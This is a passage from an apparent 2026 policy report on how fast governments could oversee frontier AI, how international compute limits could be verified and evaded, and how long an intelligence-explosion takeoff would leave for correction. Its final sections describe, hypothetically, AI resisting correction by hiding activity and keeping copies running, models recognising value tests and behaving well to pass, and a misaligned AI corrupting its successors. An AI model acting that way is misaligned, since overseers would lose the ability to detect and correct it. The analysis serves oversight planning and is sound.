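| New York RAISE Act | March 2025 | Signed December 2025 | Duties begin January 2027 | 22 months |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | April 2021 | August 2024 | Power to fine, August 2026 | 5 years 3 months |

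The dates mark different achievements. Britain quickly hired people who could test a model, but then relied on companies' goodwill for access. The United States had a similar arrangement in 2024, when OpenAI promised the US AI Safety Institute early access to a new model (The Decoder, *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*). The EU took much longer but gained legal powers. No government in these examples combines skilled staff with full access to models in training and the power to stop them.

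Legal deadlines can also be postponed, so plans for safeguards that depend on them need to allow for delay. The EU had planned to apply many of its rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as recruitment, from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reported that an amending law came into force six days before that date and postponed these rules to December 2027, with others starting in August 2028.

#### The voluntary accord

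Executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House's Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. They promised to monitor whether their systems follow human intentions and values, and to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force.

The accord may still have had an effect. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked its November assessments to the accord, which it had signed only seven weeks earlier. But the accord's promise is easier to keep than Altman's pledge of employee-level access. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI mentioned the accord but not the pledge, and feared that it was retreating to the weaker commitment.

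Governments can also act through the courts. In the same week that OpenAI announced its assessors, California sued the company, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. Such a lawsuit could change how a company behaves, but it comes after the incidents and may take years to decide.

### The atomic energy precedent

The International Atomic Energy Agency is a common model for AI oversight because it inspects a dangerous technology in many countries. It took about three years and seven months to set up. US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed an atomic energy agency to the United Nations in December 1953, governments approved its statute in October 1956, and the agency came into existence in July 1957.

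The IAEA first had to agree on safeguards rules and persuade countries to accept them, so it didn't carry out its first inspections until around 1962, more than eight years after Eisenhower's speech. These inspections covered particular facilities and materials. The agency began to apply safeguards to all the declared nuclear material in many countries only in the 1970s, after the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

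Creating the agency took less than half the time needed to begin inspections. Even with inspections, the agency could not force a country to halt its programme. It can report a violation to the UN Security Council, whose members may disagree about what to do.

An AI inspectorate may take less time to build than the International Atomic Energy Agency did. The agency needed the agreement of Cold War rivals, while a national government can send inspectors into companies under its own laws. But nuclear inspectors could count fuel rods and weigh uranium, and AI inspectors have no measurement nearly as dependable for detecting wrong values.

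### How much a shock can shorten the calendar

These timelines mostly describe institutions in ordinary times, though people usually have them in mind when they say that institutions are too slow for a takeoff. After the Hugging Face attack in July 2026, METR published an investigation in about six weeks, and about three months after the attack it had six people with employee-like access at Anthropic. Access had improved only gradually in the three years before July.

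Governments can also set up agencies quickly. Congress created the US Transportation Security Administration 69 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. A year later, federal staff were screening passengers at more than 400 airports. The agency had to hire tens of thousands of people, but it could train a screener in weeks. An AI regulator would need far fewer people, but their skills take years to acquire, and AI companies pay very highly for them.

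Governments do not always regulate quickly after a disaster. Britain's new offshore safety rules took more than seven years to apply fully after the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster, partly because an inquiry first had to establish what had gone wrong. The inquiry was probably worth the delay, since rushed rules might have addressed the wrong cause. But if the problem behind an AI disaster had to be corrected within a year or two, a government that waited for a similar inquiry could act too late.

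The minimum time needed to build government oversight therefore depends on which part is missing. In an emergency, a legislature can shorten a notice period it set, but it can't legislate away the time needed to train inspectors, although it could borrow staff from existing evaluators. After a severe shock, a government that already had a body like the UK's institute could plausibly acquire a usable stopping power within a year. For a government without the staff, two to five years seems more realistic.

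Relying on a shock is risky because the shock must be serious enough to change people's minds but mild enough for them to correct the AI afterwards. The Hugging Face attack met both conditions. A successful treacherous turn would be serious enough, but people would no longer be able to correct the AI.

Legislators could avoid some of this delay by authorising a stop in advance. US stock exchanges introduced automatic trading halts in October 1988, a year after a severe crash. When the halts were first used, in October 1997, nobody had to decide at the time whether prices had fallen too far. A law for AI could give a named official the power to halt training, or specify conditions that trigger an automatic halt.

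A condition for halting AI training would be harder to choose than the fall in share prices that halts trading. Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to publish how long they take to build a system and how long it takes to check one. A regulator could use those figures to halt further training when checking falls too far behind. METR took 12 weeks from starting work at Anthropic to publishing its assessment, more than twice the company's usual gap between system cards. The comparison is rough because METR was studying the pace of research rather than checking each model, but a full check of a model's values would probably take at least as long.

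## Verifying limits on AI development between countries

A government that stops its own AI developers leaves foreign ones free to continue. When asked about pausing dangerous AI development, US Vice President JD Vance said he did not know, partly because China might not pause. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) quotes his answer to show that people dispute whether one country can safely hold back alone. Verification lets each country check whether the other is keeping an agreement.

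Verifying limits on AI development is a secondary safeguard because it could let rival countries stop building on a suspect model without trusting each other. It does not reveal whether a model has the wrong values. Suppose American and Chinese developers use similar training methods, and researchers discover that these methods tend to produce models that hide their goals. Both governments might want to stop training more capable models until somebody solves the problem, but neither would want to stop alone. If each could verify that the other had stopped, both could stop, which would leave more time to correct the problem.

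A limit on training would do little about models already in use. To restrict those, verifiers would have to account for every copy, which is realistic only if the developer has kept the weights in a few guarded data centres. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn that protecting weights from the most capable governments could take many years.

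### Counting chips and questioning staff

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), divides verification into two tasks. Verifiers must check that declared AI work is what its owner claims and follows the agreed rules. They must also check that nobody is doing undeclared AI work, in known data centres or hidden ones.

Most verification proposals focus on AI chips, because advanced chips are hard to make, while data and algorithms are easy to copy. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the Dutch company ASML makes all the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the advanced processors.

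The simplest method is to send inspectors. Countries would declare their data centres and keep a registry of who owns each chip and where it is. Inspectors would check a random sample of chips against the registry, then install cameras and watch the exits so that nobody could secretly move chips. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to similar monitoring of missile production under the START treaty.

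Counting chips shows where they are but not what they are doing. In an emergency, a country could switch off its chips and let inspectors confirm that they were drawing no power. This would be reliable, but it would stop every useful service running on them.

Whistleblower programmes and interviews could reveal violations that inspectors miss, and they need little new technology. Their effectiveness depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. If a secret project needs 300 people, and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. If AI systems did most of the work and the project needed only 30 people, the chance would fall to about 26%. Whistleblowing could become less effective during a takeoff for this reason.

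### Checking what the chips are doing

Sensors outside a chip can measure its power use and its traffic with other chips. Training and inference tend to produce different patterns, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that software has recognised AI training from such measurements with 95% accuracy. But the data came from a cooperative setting, and nobody has systematically tested the method against people trying to fool it. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a government might disguise training as inference by running it 20% slower. They think temporary access to the code would help, because inspectors could record the pattern of a permitted job and later look for departures from it.

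Countries could also limit the connections between chips. A data centre might be divided into groups of 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to everything else. A group could still run a model that answers questions in text, but it could not exchange data quickly enough to join a large training run. Scher and Thiergart consider this one of the most effective options if countries need verification soon, because it uses existing technology and inspectors never see the code. It could fail if developers found ways to train with less communication between groups, and it might prevent permitted work with images or video.

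A more flexible method puts a small secure processor next to each AI chip, inside a case that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. The processor could record what the chip does, limit its work, or control which other chips it communicates with. Technicians could add it to existing chips. Both countries would have to be sure that neither had built in a secret way around it, but they could build or inspect it together because it does not need the most advanced manufacturing.

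Security features inside AI chips could also help verify limits. For example, servers at known locations could check roughly where a chip is by sending it messages and timing its replies. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds is at most 300 km from the server. The chip would sign its replies with a secret key, but anyone who extracted that key could use another machine to reply from the approved site while the chip ran elsewhere.

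Countries would also have trouble trusting new security features inside advanced chips. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative report *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) explains that nobody can verify the entire structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it.

#### Re-running declared work

A data centre's owner could keep records of its work and let verifiers repeat some of it in a data centre that both countries trust. Only the verdict would leave the trusted data centre, so neither country would see the other's models or data.

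The verifiers need to know that the data centre's owner has not altered its records. Cankaya and colleagues propose a device that computes a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of all the data entering or leaving the data centre. The verifiers keep the hashes and the owner keeps the data. If the verifiers later ask for the data behind a hash, any alteration will produce a different hash. The device is meant to stop anyone from sending out the results of secret work unnoticed, but it does not prevent the work itself.

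Verifiers can check a random sample of the records. If a share p of them is false, the chance of finding at least one false record in k checks is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

With 3,200 checks, verifiers have a 96% chance of catching an owner who falsifies one record in a thousand, but only a 0.3% chance of catching one who falsifies one in a million.

The owner must then show that too little computing time remains unexplained for a violation. For example, 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If verifiers confirm how the owner used 95% of them, 360,000 chip-hours remain unexplained. That would be too little for a forbidden training run that needed a million chip-hours, but three such sites could complete the run together.

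Repeating AI work exactly is also difficult, because the same calculation can give slightly different results. This leaves some room to hide data. Building a trusted data centre may be even harder, since both countries must be confident that nobody has tampered with its chips.

The same facility could test models for wrong values without revealing their weights. Verifiers could confirm that the tested model was the one in use and that nobody had changed the result. They could not improve the test, so if a model with wrong values recognised it and behaved well, the model would pass and verifiers would confirm a misleading result.

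### Finding undeclared chips

None of these checks covers a chip that inspectors don't know about. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI has located facilities containing about 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. Epoch AI looked only for large facilities, so a government could find more. Epoch AI also traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, hundreds of thousands and possibly millions have no known owner.

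Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A government could avoid detection by using smaller sites. Scher and Thiergart give the example of dividing 100,000 chips among 20 data centres. Even if this made training 30% more expensive, a government could easily afford it.

Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips needed to train a model. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that efficiency improves about threefold each year. At that rate, a training run that needs 90,000 chips today would need 10,000 in two years, which is close to the smallest number that satellites can reliably find. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden chips would fail before other parts of an agreement did.

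Tracking chips from the factory is more promising, but it works only for chips made after tracking begins. Each year of delay adds chips that inspectors will later have to find, so tracking is worth starting before countries agree on any limit.

### Published lead times

The table gives the main published estimates. The estimate from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, comes from a report by Aarne and colleagues that Ansari cites.

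| Method | Source | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections and chip counts | Scher and Thiergart | Could start at once, given access |
| Continuous monitoring of data centre entrances and exits | Scher and Thiergart | Less than 2 years |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Baker and colleagues | Little preparation; no figure |
| Verification devices outside the AI chip | Harack and colleagues | Perhaps several months |
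| Secure processor added to existing chips | Scher and Thiergart | 1–3 years |
| New chips with stronger security | Scher and Thiergart | 2–5 years, including replacement of the stock |
| Governance features built into chips | CNAS, cited by Ansari | 18 months to 4 years to develop, then 4 years to spread |
| Chips that can run models but not train them | Scher and Thiergart | At least 2 years, plus mass production |
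| Verifiable rules for AI work in data centres | Harack and colleagues | A few years |

These are all expert judgements about systems that nobody has built at this scale. Scher and Thiergart say they made their estimates quickly and have low confidence in most of them. Baker and colleagues give no dates but say which methods are ready. Staff-based methods could provide some assurance with little preparation, but people could probably bypass the devices and built-in features without much more research into securing them.

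The CNAS estimate for built-in features totals five and a half to eight years, compared with two to five in Scher and Thiergart's estimate for new chips. Part of the gap may come from how quickly each expects new chips to replace old ones. If total computing power doubled every six months, chips made in the past two years would provide about 94% of it. But the older chips could still do as much forbidden work as before, so a country could have secure chips in nearly all its data centres and still have enough old ones to break the agreement.

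#### Dependence on political will

The estimates also depend on governments wanting verification to work. Scher and Thiergart assume a worldwide commitment comparable to the US response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, and call their assumptions very optimistic. Harack and colleagues say that without political will, AI work will remain largely unverifiable. "At once, given access" can therefore mean after years of negotiation. The International Atomic Energy Agency needed such negotiation, and its first inspections came more than eight years after Eisenhower proposed the agency.

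Before they are ready to sign an agreement, governments can fund prototypes of verification tools and keep AI data centres away from secret military equipment, so that foreign inspectors could later enter without seeing it. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests testing the tools on export controls, which already restrict where companies may sell chips. The location checks it describes are not yet part of export enforcement, but engineers could build them with existing technology.

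#### What engineers had built by late 2026

Two years after Scher and Thiergart wrote, most of the published progress was in designs and small tests. In April 2026, Ansari rated 20 hardware methods and found that those most needed for treaties were the least mature. For example, there was no working prototype of a secure meter inside a chip that would count the chip's operations.

In June, Cankaya and colleagues published the design for their hashing device and estimated that a small team could build a demonstration version in a few months. In November, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) described a test of external sensors on a single Nvidia H200 chip. The researcher recorded the chip's electrical current during different kinds of work, including training hidden within declared inference. An agreement would need sensors that worked on thousands of chips, even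 when the owners tried to disguise what the chips were doing.

Companies have also begun to sell more chips specialised for inference. MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's report says these would probably be inefficient for training large models, but a determined government might still be able to use them for it. For a treaty, engineers would have to design inference chips that made such training impractical.

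A basic system of inspections, cameras and switched-off chips could plausibly work within a year or two of a serious agreement. Devices that allow permitted work while reliably detecting cheating seem more likely to take three to five years, or longer if they require new chips. Countries could start with the basic system and build the devices during a pause, but they would lose many useful AI services in the meantime.

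### Why an agreement may weaken over time

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models a leading country and a follower that pause AI development under an agreement but keep adding computing power. If the follower secretly resumes development, the extra computing power lets it catch up faster, so the leader has less time to detect the work and respond.

The follower starts six months behind. It improves through its own research and by learning from the leader, and the second source provides 81% of its initial progress. When the leader stops, the follower has less and less to learn from it as the gap closes. In a simplified version with steady research, let u be the speed of learning from the leader divided by the speed of the follower's own research when the leader stops. Catching up then takes

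(1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u

times the original lag. If u is 3.9, the result is about 2, so a six-month lag takes 12 months to close.

Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and research capacity doubles every year. A secret project that begins later in the pause therefore starts with the same models but can do more research. The catch-up time does not halve after a year because the follower makes part of its progress by learning from the leader, and that part does not speed up.

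| Month of the pause | Catch-up time | Discoveries per month needed to deter cheating | Value of cooperating after paying for monitoring | Could cooperation continue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 0.032 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 0.045 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 0.054 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 0.067 | 0.70 | No |

#### The price of deterrence

Gan assigns values to the possible outcomes. Keeping the agreement is worth 2.5 to each country before the cost of monitoring, and an open race is worth 1. Cheating is worth 3.2 if it succeeds, but if the other country discovers it in time and restarts its own programme, both countries get the value of a race. Cheating does not pay if the chance of timely discovery is at least

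(3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1) ≈ 32%.

If a secret project needs w months to catch up, and monitors would discover it at an average rate of m times a month, the chance that they discover it in that time is 1 − e^(−mw). A 32% chance requires m to be about 0.386/w, so a shorter catch-up time requires more monitoring.

Monitoring at rate m costs each country 27m, and cooperation is worth only 1.5 more than a race, so neither country will pay for a rate above 1.5/27, or about 0.056. At that rate, deterrence requires a catch-up time of at least 6.89 months. In Gan's example, the catch-up time falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9, after which at least one country would rather race than pay for enough monitoring.

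If monitoring costs half as much, the countries can afford twice as much of it, and cooperation can continue until month 31.8. After that, the 36-month pause would end before a cheat could catch up, and the model no longer applies. If monitoring costs twice as much, cooperation is impossible from the start. Even at the original cost, a two-month delay in restarting means cooperation can continue only until month 10.9.

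#### What Gan's dates depend on

Gan chose the values of the outcomes, the underlying risks of catastrophe and the cost of monitoring. The example also assumes that restarting involves no delay and that the follower has a fixed 12 months to respond if the leader cheats. The six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time come from the AI Futures Project's scenario with an 18-month takeoff. None of these inputs is a measurement, and Gan says the final dates are not estimates of how long a treaty would last.

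The result also depends on a temporary lead being valuable. In one run of the model, the follower overtakes the leader during the pause, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the most advanced level first. If only reaching that level first mattered, the follower would gain no decisive advantage by cheating.

Deterrence in this model is also a low standard for preventing irreversible harm, because with a 32% chance of discovery, a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. Reducing that chance to 10% at the start of the pause would require m to be about 0.19, at a cost of 5.2, more than three times what each country gains by cooperating.

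Fear of catastrophe can also make the threat to restart less believable. Gan's takeoff simulation gives an 80% chance of catastrophe if both countries race. In Gan's agreement model, a leader facing that risk would at first rather keep waiting than join a race, so monitoring cannot deter the follower. Safety research during the pause makes a race less dangerous and so makes cooperation possible, but only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

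More evenly matched countries would have less time to respond. A follower six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, so an agreement at the original monitoring cost could never start. But if both countries committed to the same safety research and verified it, cooperation in the main example could last until month 25.5.

The catch-up time shrinks because the countries keep adding chips, so an agreement that also stopped this growth would remove the main cause. Inspectors could check such a limit by counting chips and monitoring factories, without knowing what each chip was doing. The limit would be politically harder to accept, because countries would also give up extra computing power they wanted for permitted uses.

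## How much time a rapid takeoff would leave

Published estimates of how long a takeoff would last range from a few weeks to several years, including 18 months in Gan's model of an international pause. Forecasters disagree mainly about how much AI will speed up AI research and what would hold that research back.

### The feedback loop

AI systems already do some of the research used to build better ones. If each new system does that research better, the next may arrive sooner. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good called this an intelligence explosion. He thought it would "unquestionably" follow once a machine surpassed people at every intellectual activity, but he did not account for research getting harder as the easy ideas run out.

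A simple model includes both effects. Let A be the level of AI software, measured by how much research a fixed number of chips can do with it. Two numbers decide how fast A grows:

- a is the return to research effort. Doubling the effort multiplies the speed of progress by 2^a. It is usually below 1, because researchers duplicate some of one another's work.
- b measures how much harder ideas become to find. Each doubling of A divides the speed of progress by 2^b.

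If AI does all the research, doubling A also doubles the research effort. The growth rate of A is then proportional to

A^(a − b),

and each doubling multiplies the time needed for the next one by 2^(b − a). Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, derives the same equation from a 1995 model of economic growth, with AI systems in place of human researchers.

The table follows ten doublings, which multiply A by about 1,000, when the first doubling takes 3 months.

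| a − b | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 5.6 months | 42 months |
| 0 | 3 months | 30 months |
| 0.1 | 1.6 months | 22 months |
| 0.3 | 2 weeks | 14 months |

Small differences in a − b change the total threefold, and nobody has measured a or b precisely. The total also depends on how long the first doubling takes, so if it took 6 months instead of 3, every figure in the table would double. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates that algorithms now become between 3 and 10 times more efficient each year. That is one doubling every 3.6 to 7.6 months while people still do much of the research, so 3 months is a reasonable starting point for AI that does all of it. Ten doublings is an arbitrary choice, because nobody knows how many separate human-level AI from superintelligence.

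### What the model leaves out

Taken literally, the bottom row reaches infinity after 16 months, because the later doublings take almost no time. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen. He points out that such equations ignore the generation time, which is how long it takes to train a system and put it to work before it can help build its successor. Ord proves that, however large each improvement is, growth cannot become infinite in a finite time unless the generation time falls towards zero. Growth could still be faster than exponential for a while.

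Training runs for leading models can take three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). If each generation brings one doubling and takes at least two months, ten doublings take about 21 months instead of 14 when a − b is 0.3. Developers could weaken this limit by improving one model repeatedly after its main training, or by making larger jumps between generations.

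The most serious omission is computing power for experiments. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, once AI reached expert level at today's running costs. But those researchers would need the same chips to test their ideas, so most might spend their time waiting. The limited data suggest that better software alone could not produce an explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. The limit is much looser if small experiments reliably predict what will work at large scale. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed.

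Progress can also stall because AI improves only part of the work. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI makes one of them 1,000 times more efficient. Overall efficiency only about doubles, because the other process still uses as much computing power as before. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts in which progress accelerates until the parts AI hasn't improved hold it back.

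Data could also limit the speed of a takeoff. AI can generate its own practice problems in mathematics and programming and check the answers quickly. In biology, it may have to wait for slow and expensive experiments.

### Published estimates

In 2023 the researcher Tom Davidson published a model of AI takeoff that included growing investment, better chips and gradual automation. He measured takeoff as the time from AI that could do 20% of cognitive work to AI that could do all of it, and assumed that the second would need about 10,000 times as much effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) as the first. The model's median estimate for takeoff was three years.

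Davidson and Tom Houlden later considered only software progress in work for Forethought. They guessed that an explosion would have about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, also from Forethought, argues more broadly that a century of technological progress might happen in under a decade. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while AI's total cognitive labour grows more than 500 times as fast as humanity's. Once the two totals are similar, overall research effort would therefore grow far faster than before.

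Chan and colleagues use historical estimates of the ratio a/b, which average between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. If a were 0.6, a − b would be between 0.1 and 0.28, close to the values in the table's two accelerating rows. They calculate that if the ratio stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would become ten times faster within about 18 months of full automation. A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

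The 18-month scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, begins when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. In Gan's version, a developer running at full speed uses half its computing power to improve its models. Gan also repeats the analysis with a 36-month takeoff.

| Estimate | Start | End | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2023 | AI can do 20% of cognitive work | AI can do all of it | 3 years (median) |
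| Chan and colleagues | AI does all AI research | AI progress is ten times faster | About 18 months, if nothing else limits it |
| AI Futures Project scenario, as used by Gan | AI automates machine-learning engineering | AI surpasses scientists in every field | 18 months |

The rows have different start and end points, and none ends at the "strong superintelligence" that Bostrom used to mark the end of a takeoff. They are more reliable for comparing assumptions than for forecasting. Sarma and colleagues note that nobody has independently validated the influential models in this field, and recommend that outsiders look for flaws in the takeoff models in particular.

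Forecasters have also changed their minds about when a takeoff would start. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reports that one of the scenario's main forecasters moved their median date from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing it. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) then put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model, largely because the forecasters expected AI to speed up research less before that point. A later start gives people more time to prepare, but it does not make the takeoff longer.

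#### Sceptical estimates

In a METR survey from August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, who have strong records of prediction, gave 8%. Both groups thought even this modest acceleration was unlikely, but they answered before AI agents took over much of the coding at AI companies.

Luuk (2026) argues in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* that experiments take time however clever the experimenter is. He simulated a researcher who tests ideas one at a time. Greater intelligence helps the researcher choose the next idea but does not speed up the test. If one researcher deliberately picks the best idea 90% of the time and another does so 10% of the time, and both otherwise choose at random, the first can be at most nine times as fast. When each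 test took 100 times as long, even a perfect researcher needed about 95 times as long to finish.

The simulation assumes that intelligence never leads to a quicker test, although good scientists often find one. Luuk also accepts that the argument is weaker for purely digital work, which includes most AI research. The argument gives more reason to expect delays later in a takeoff, when an AI would have to turn its abilities into new materials, medicines or factories.

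### What happened in 2026

AI companies have reported rapid growth in their own use of AI. According to Chan and colleagues, AI wrote over 80% of the code that Anthropic approved in May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. The share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from about 1% early in 2026 to 26% in August. An OpenAI chart reproduced by Willison (2026) shows the median researcher's daily AI spending rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August.

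These figures measure how much AI work the companies use, not how much faster their research goes. Anthropic's engineers merged roughly eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but that does not mean they made eight times as many discoveries.

METR tested research ability more directly by having six AI models try to speed up the training of a small language model. People had already made the training 33 times faster, and The Decoder reports that the agents added little. However, their budget was at most $10,000. METR roughly estimated that each 1% gain had taken about $2,500 of human researchers' time, so $10,000 of human work would have produced only about a 4% gain.

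Anthropic reported in a system card that it had found no sustained doubling in the pace of its AI progress. In autumn, however, METR estimated that the company was by then improving its models about twice as fast. A single doubling of pace would halve the length of a takeoff, but it wouldn't show that the loop sustains itself. The loop is self-sustaining only if each improvement brings the next one sooner even when the company adds no people or chips.

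#### Whether the loop sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score. By their figures, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. They also assume that doubling research effort doubles algorithmic efficiency (a return to research of 1), because both have roughly tripled each year. The loop sustains itself only if a 4.5-point gain at least doubles research effort, which means roughly 15% more effort per point.

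To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues compared a February 2025 model that brought no clear benefit to engineers with later models that Anthropic's staff said made them four times as productive. The models were about 16 points apart, so a fourfold gain works out to 9% per point. At that rate, doubling algorithmic efficiency would increase research effort by slightly less than half. They conclude that the loop does not yet sustain itself, although it seems to be getting stronger.

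The 9% figure may be too high, because the staff probably overestimated their gain and coding faster doesn't speed up research by the same amount. But it is also an average over all 16 points, so it could understate the recent gain. If AI brought no benefit over the first 8 points and the whole fourfold gain came over the last 8, the recent figure would be 19% per point, above the threshold.

The threshold depends on the assumed return to research. If the return were 1.2, the low end of the range used by Chan and colleagues, the loop would need only about 13% for each point. At 1.9 it would need about 8%, so 9% would be enough. The two papers may not measure the return in the same way, but the comparison shows that a small change would reverse the conclusion. In a note published by METR (2026), Cunningham and his co-author Parker Whitfill say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

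### Abrupt or gradual takeoff

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of superintelligence, expected an abrupt takeoff. Luuk quotes his 2008 premise that after a critical point, self-improvement "reaches superintelligence on a timescale of weeks or less". Bostrom argued more generally in *Superintelligence* that a system improves at a rate equal to the effort put into improving it divided by its resistance to improvement. Once the AI supplies most of that effort, each improvement adds more effort, so progress could suddenly accelerate unless resistance rises just as fast.

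Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied in a 2018 essay that before anyone builds an AI that is extremely good at research, someone will build one that is slightly worse. Many companies would compete to use it, so they would already have made the easiest gains before the better AI arrived. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. Even a four-year doubling would be far faster than any growth in history.

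The economist Robin Hanson doubted that one project could get far ahead of everyone else. He thinks progress comes from many small innovations spread across the economy, with each company depending on what the others discover. But he has also suggested that intelligent machines could eventually make the whole economy double every few weeks, so he disagrees with Yudkowsky more about where the growth would happen than about how fast it could be.

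The evidence so far fits Christiano's and Hanson's views better. AI wrote most of Anthropic's code well before it could run the company's research, and several companies have similar systems. But gradual automation can produce an abrupt acceleration near the end. Suppose AI does its share of the research almost instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed. If AI does 90% of the work, research can be at most ten times faster. At 99% the maximum is 100 times, and once AI does all of it, human speed no longer limits research.

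A gradual start can also mislead people about how much time remains. On Gan's full-speed path, AI covers the first half of the distance between the two milestones in about 15 months and the second half in 3. After 12 months it has covered about 29%. Somebody who assumed that average pace would continue would expect another 29 months, but only 6 remain.

### Whether the leader could become a singleton

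A singleton is more likely if the takeoff is shorter than the leader's lead, because the leader could then finish before any rival had started. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate from May 2026 that open-weight models were 4 months behind the best closed ones. Gan's model uses a lead of 6 months. Both leads are much shorter than the simple model's takeoffs of 14 to 42 months, so a rival would start well before the leader finished.

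However, a fixed lead in months can become a very large lead in ability. The next table applies the simple model to a leader and a rival that starts 6 months later and makes the same progress.

| a − b | Leader completes ten doublings | Rival's doublings by then | Leader's software advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | Month 42 | 8.9 | 2 times |
| 0 | Month 30 | 8.0 | 4 times |
| 0.1 | Month 22 | 6.6 | 11 times |
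| 0.3 | Month 14 | 3.3 | 100 times |

In the bottom row, the leader can do about 100 times as much research as its rival with the same chips. If a decisive advantage depends mainly on this kind of gap, the leader could gain one even if it finishes no more than 6 months ahead. Chan and colleagues warn that a state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one this way, for example in cyberspace.

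This might not happen, for several reasons. The rival could copy published methods, hire the leader's staff or steal its models instead of discovering everything itself. It might also attack the leader's data centres before the gap became too large, which would prevent a singleton but start a war. To control the world, the leader would need weapons, factories and people to obey its orders as well as better software, and Luuk's argument about slow experiments applies to many of those.

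The leader might also be too divided to act as one agent. According to Astral Codex Ten, if developers in *AI 2027* align their AI, power falls by default to at most a few dozen technology executives and US officials, who disagree too much to impose a crushing dictatorship. An AI with the wrong values might not be divided in this way, because its copies could share the same goal.

On present evidence, a single developer's AI probably would not become a singleton unless the takeoff lasted only weeks or accelerated as sharply as in the bottom row. Measured leads are a weak basis for confidence, though, because they compare only released models. A company that stopped releasing its best models and used them only for research could have a longer lead than outsiders knew.

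Having several powerful AIs would not guarantee correction either, since models trained in similar ways might share the same value-loading error.

### Why the correction window may close before takeoff ends

An AI needs only a few skills to resist correction, such as finding software flaws, hiding its activity and keeping copies of itself running. Cunningham and colleagues expect that AI would improve fastest at tasks with answers that a computer can check quickly, including programming and mathematics. Those skills are much closer to the ones an AI would need to escape its developer than to the ones it would need to cure diseases or run factories. People could therefore lose control of a system that still seemed quite limited in most respects.

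Chan and colleagues point out that automation also makes researchers less able to correct errors, because as they do less of the work, they have fewer chances to notice problems and lose the expertise to fix them. A misaligned AI could also corrupt the training of its successors. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that AI able to build its own successors might increase the risk of people losing control.

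Ord adds that faster progress would bring larger jumps between one released model and the next. Society might then never get a warning like the Hugging Face attack, which came from a model capable enough to reveal a problem but too weak to make it irreversible.

The next table uses the simple model to show how much an early loss of control would matter, assuming that AI becomes able to resist correction after two, five or ten doublings.

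| a − b | Window if AI can resist after 2 doublings | After 5 doublings | After 10 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 6.2 months | 17 months | 42 months |
| 0 | 6 months | 15 months | 30 months |
| 0.1 | 5.8 months | 13 months | 22 months |
| 0.3 | 5.4 months | 10 months | 14 months |

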